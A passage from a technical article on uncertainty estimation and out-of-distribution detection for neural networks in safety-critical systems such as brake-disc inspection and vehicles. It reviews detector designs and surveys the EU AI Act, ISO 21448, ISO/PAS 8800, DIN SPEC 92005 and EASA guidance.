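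The 1% in this calculation has to be the share of the network's own dangerous errors that the check misses. A detector built into the network uses the same internal features, so an input that causes the network to make an error may also cause the detector to miss it. Hodge and colleagues call built-in detectors filters and separate ones wrappers. A wrapper's judgement is more independent, but it adds a second model that engineers have to test and maintain.

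Their review also describes what detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can contribute before a system goes into operation.

| Stage of development | Use of OOD detection |
|---|---|
| Specification | Define the limits of the operational design domain and the detection and false-alarm rates that the detector has to reach |
| Data collection | Find gaps, irrelevant cases and wrong labels |
| Training and verification | Find conditions that the network has not learned, and help decide whether it is ready for release |
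| Operation | Find single unusual inputs, gradual shifts and new kinds of situation |

The review gives several warnings about using these techniques in a safety case. A detector's accuracy does not measure safety, though some researchers treat it as if it did. A system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. An input's familiarity is also not a reliable guide to whether it is dangerous. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it can take, which matters most for a machine that has to react.

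Hodge and colleagues also consider deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, and suitable only for verification and for systems with low safety requirements. They base this on earlier literature, not their own tests. Their judgement is reasonable if the estimator is the only protection against a fatal error, but less convincing if it works alongside a physical consistency check and a reliable fallback, because the required detection rate is then much lower.

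### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and two of its articles are directly relevant to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding relying on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state its accuracy. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. A good estimator helps with both articles, but neither requires one or sets a numerical target.

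These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for complying with it are late. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

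The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", which partly determines whether a system is high-risk. The system's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the European Union's explanation, quality control of aspects unrelated to safety does not count. A network that looks for cosmetic scratches on brake discs would therefore not be a safety component, while one that looks for cracks is harder to classify.

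Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes detailed vehicle and aviation rules on AI. The articles that add this duty to the vehicle and aviation laws apply from 27 July 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Most of the more specific guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a function has no defect but isn't good enough for the situation. It calls the conditions that set off these hazards triggering conditions. For example, heavy rain might make a detector report a car that isn't there, causing the vehicle to brake. Developers have to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Patel and Jung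 note that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and doesn't explain what holds in another, so they test a cut-off separately in each new condition.

ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, covers systems that meet their safety requirements for only some possible inputs. According to Patel and Jung, developers have to identify this limitation and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. If a LiDAR detector's error limit holds only in clear weather, that team can add another sensor or prevent automated driving in rain. Neither ISO document prescribes an uncertainty estimator or a numerical limit for one.

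DIN SPEC 92005, published by the German standards body DIN (2024), is the only one of these documents devoted to uncertainty in machine learning. Its requirements and recommendations cover 12 topics, including calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence and integration into the system. Common calibration measures and methods are in an annex marked "informative", so developers don't have to use them. The worked examples are a drone that combines several sensors to land and a traffic-sign recogniser with an uncertainty wrapper. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* recommends the specification. The institute developed the wrapper, helped to write the specification and provided the deputy chairman, who admits that he is "somewhat biased".

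In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper with non-binding guidance on machine-learning applications that assist or work with people. Valentin and colleagues describe their landing aid as a step towards meeting such expectations, but say that full compliance would require testing the calibration and the consistency check across a wide range of operating conditions.

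An engineer therefore can't justify a 1% limit on passed defective discs, or a rejection threshold of 13.8, by citing one of these documents. Either number has to come from the application's risk analysis, and the engineer has to explain it in the safety case well enough for an assessor to challenge it.
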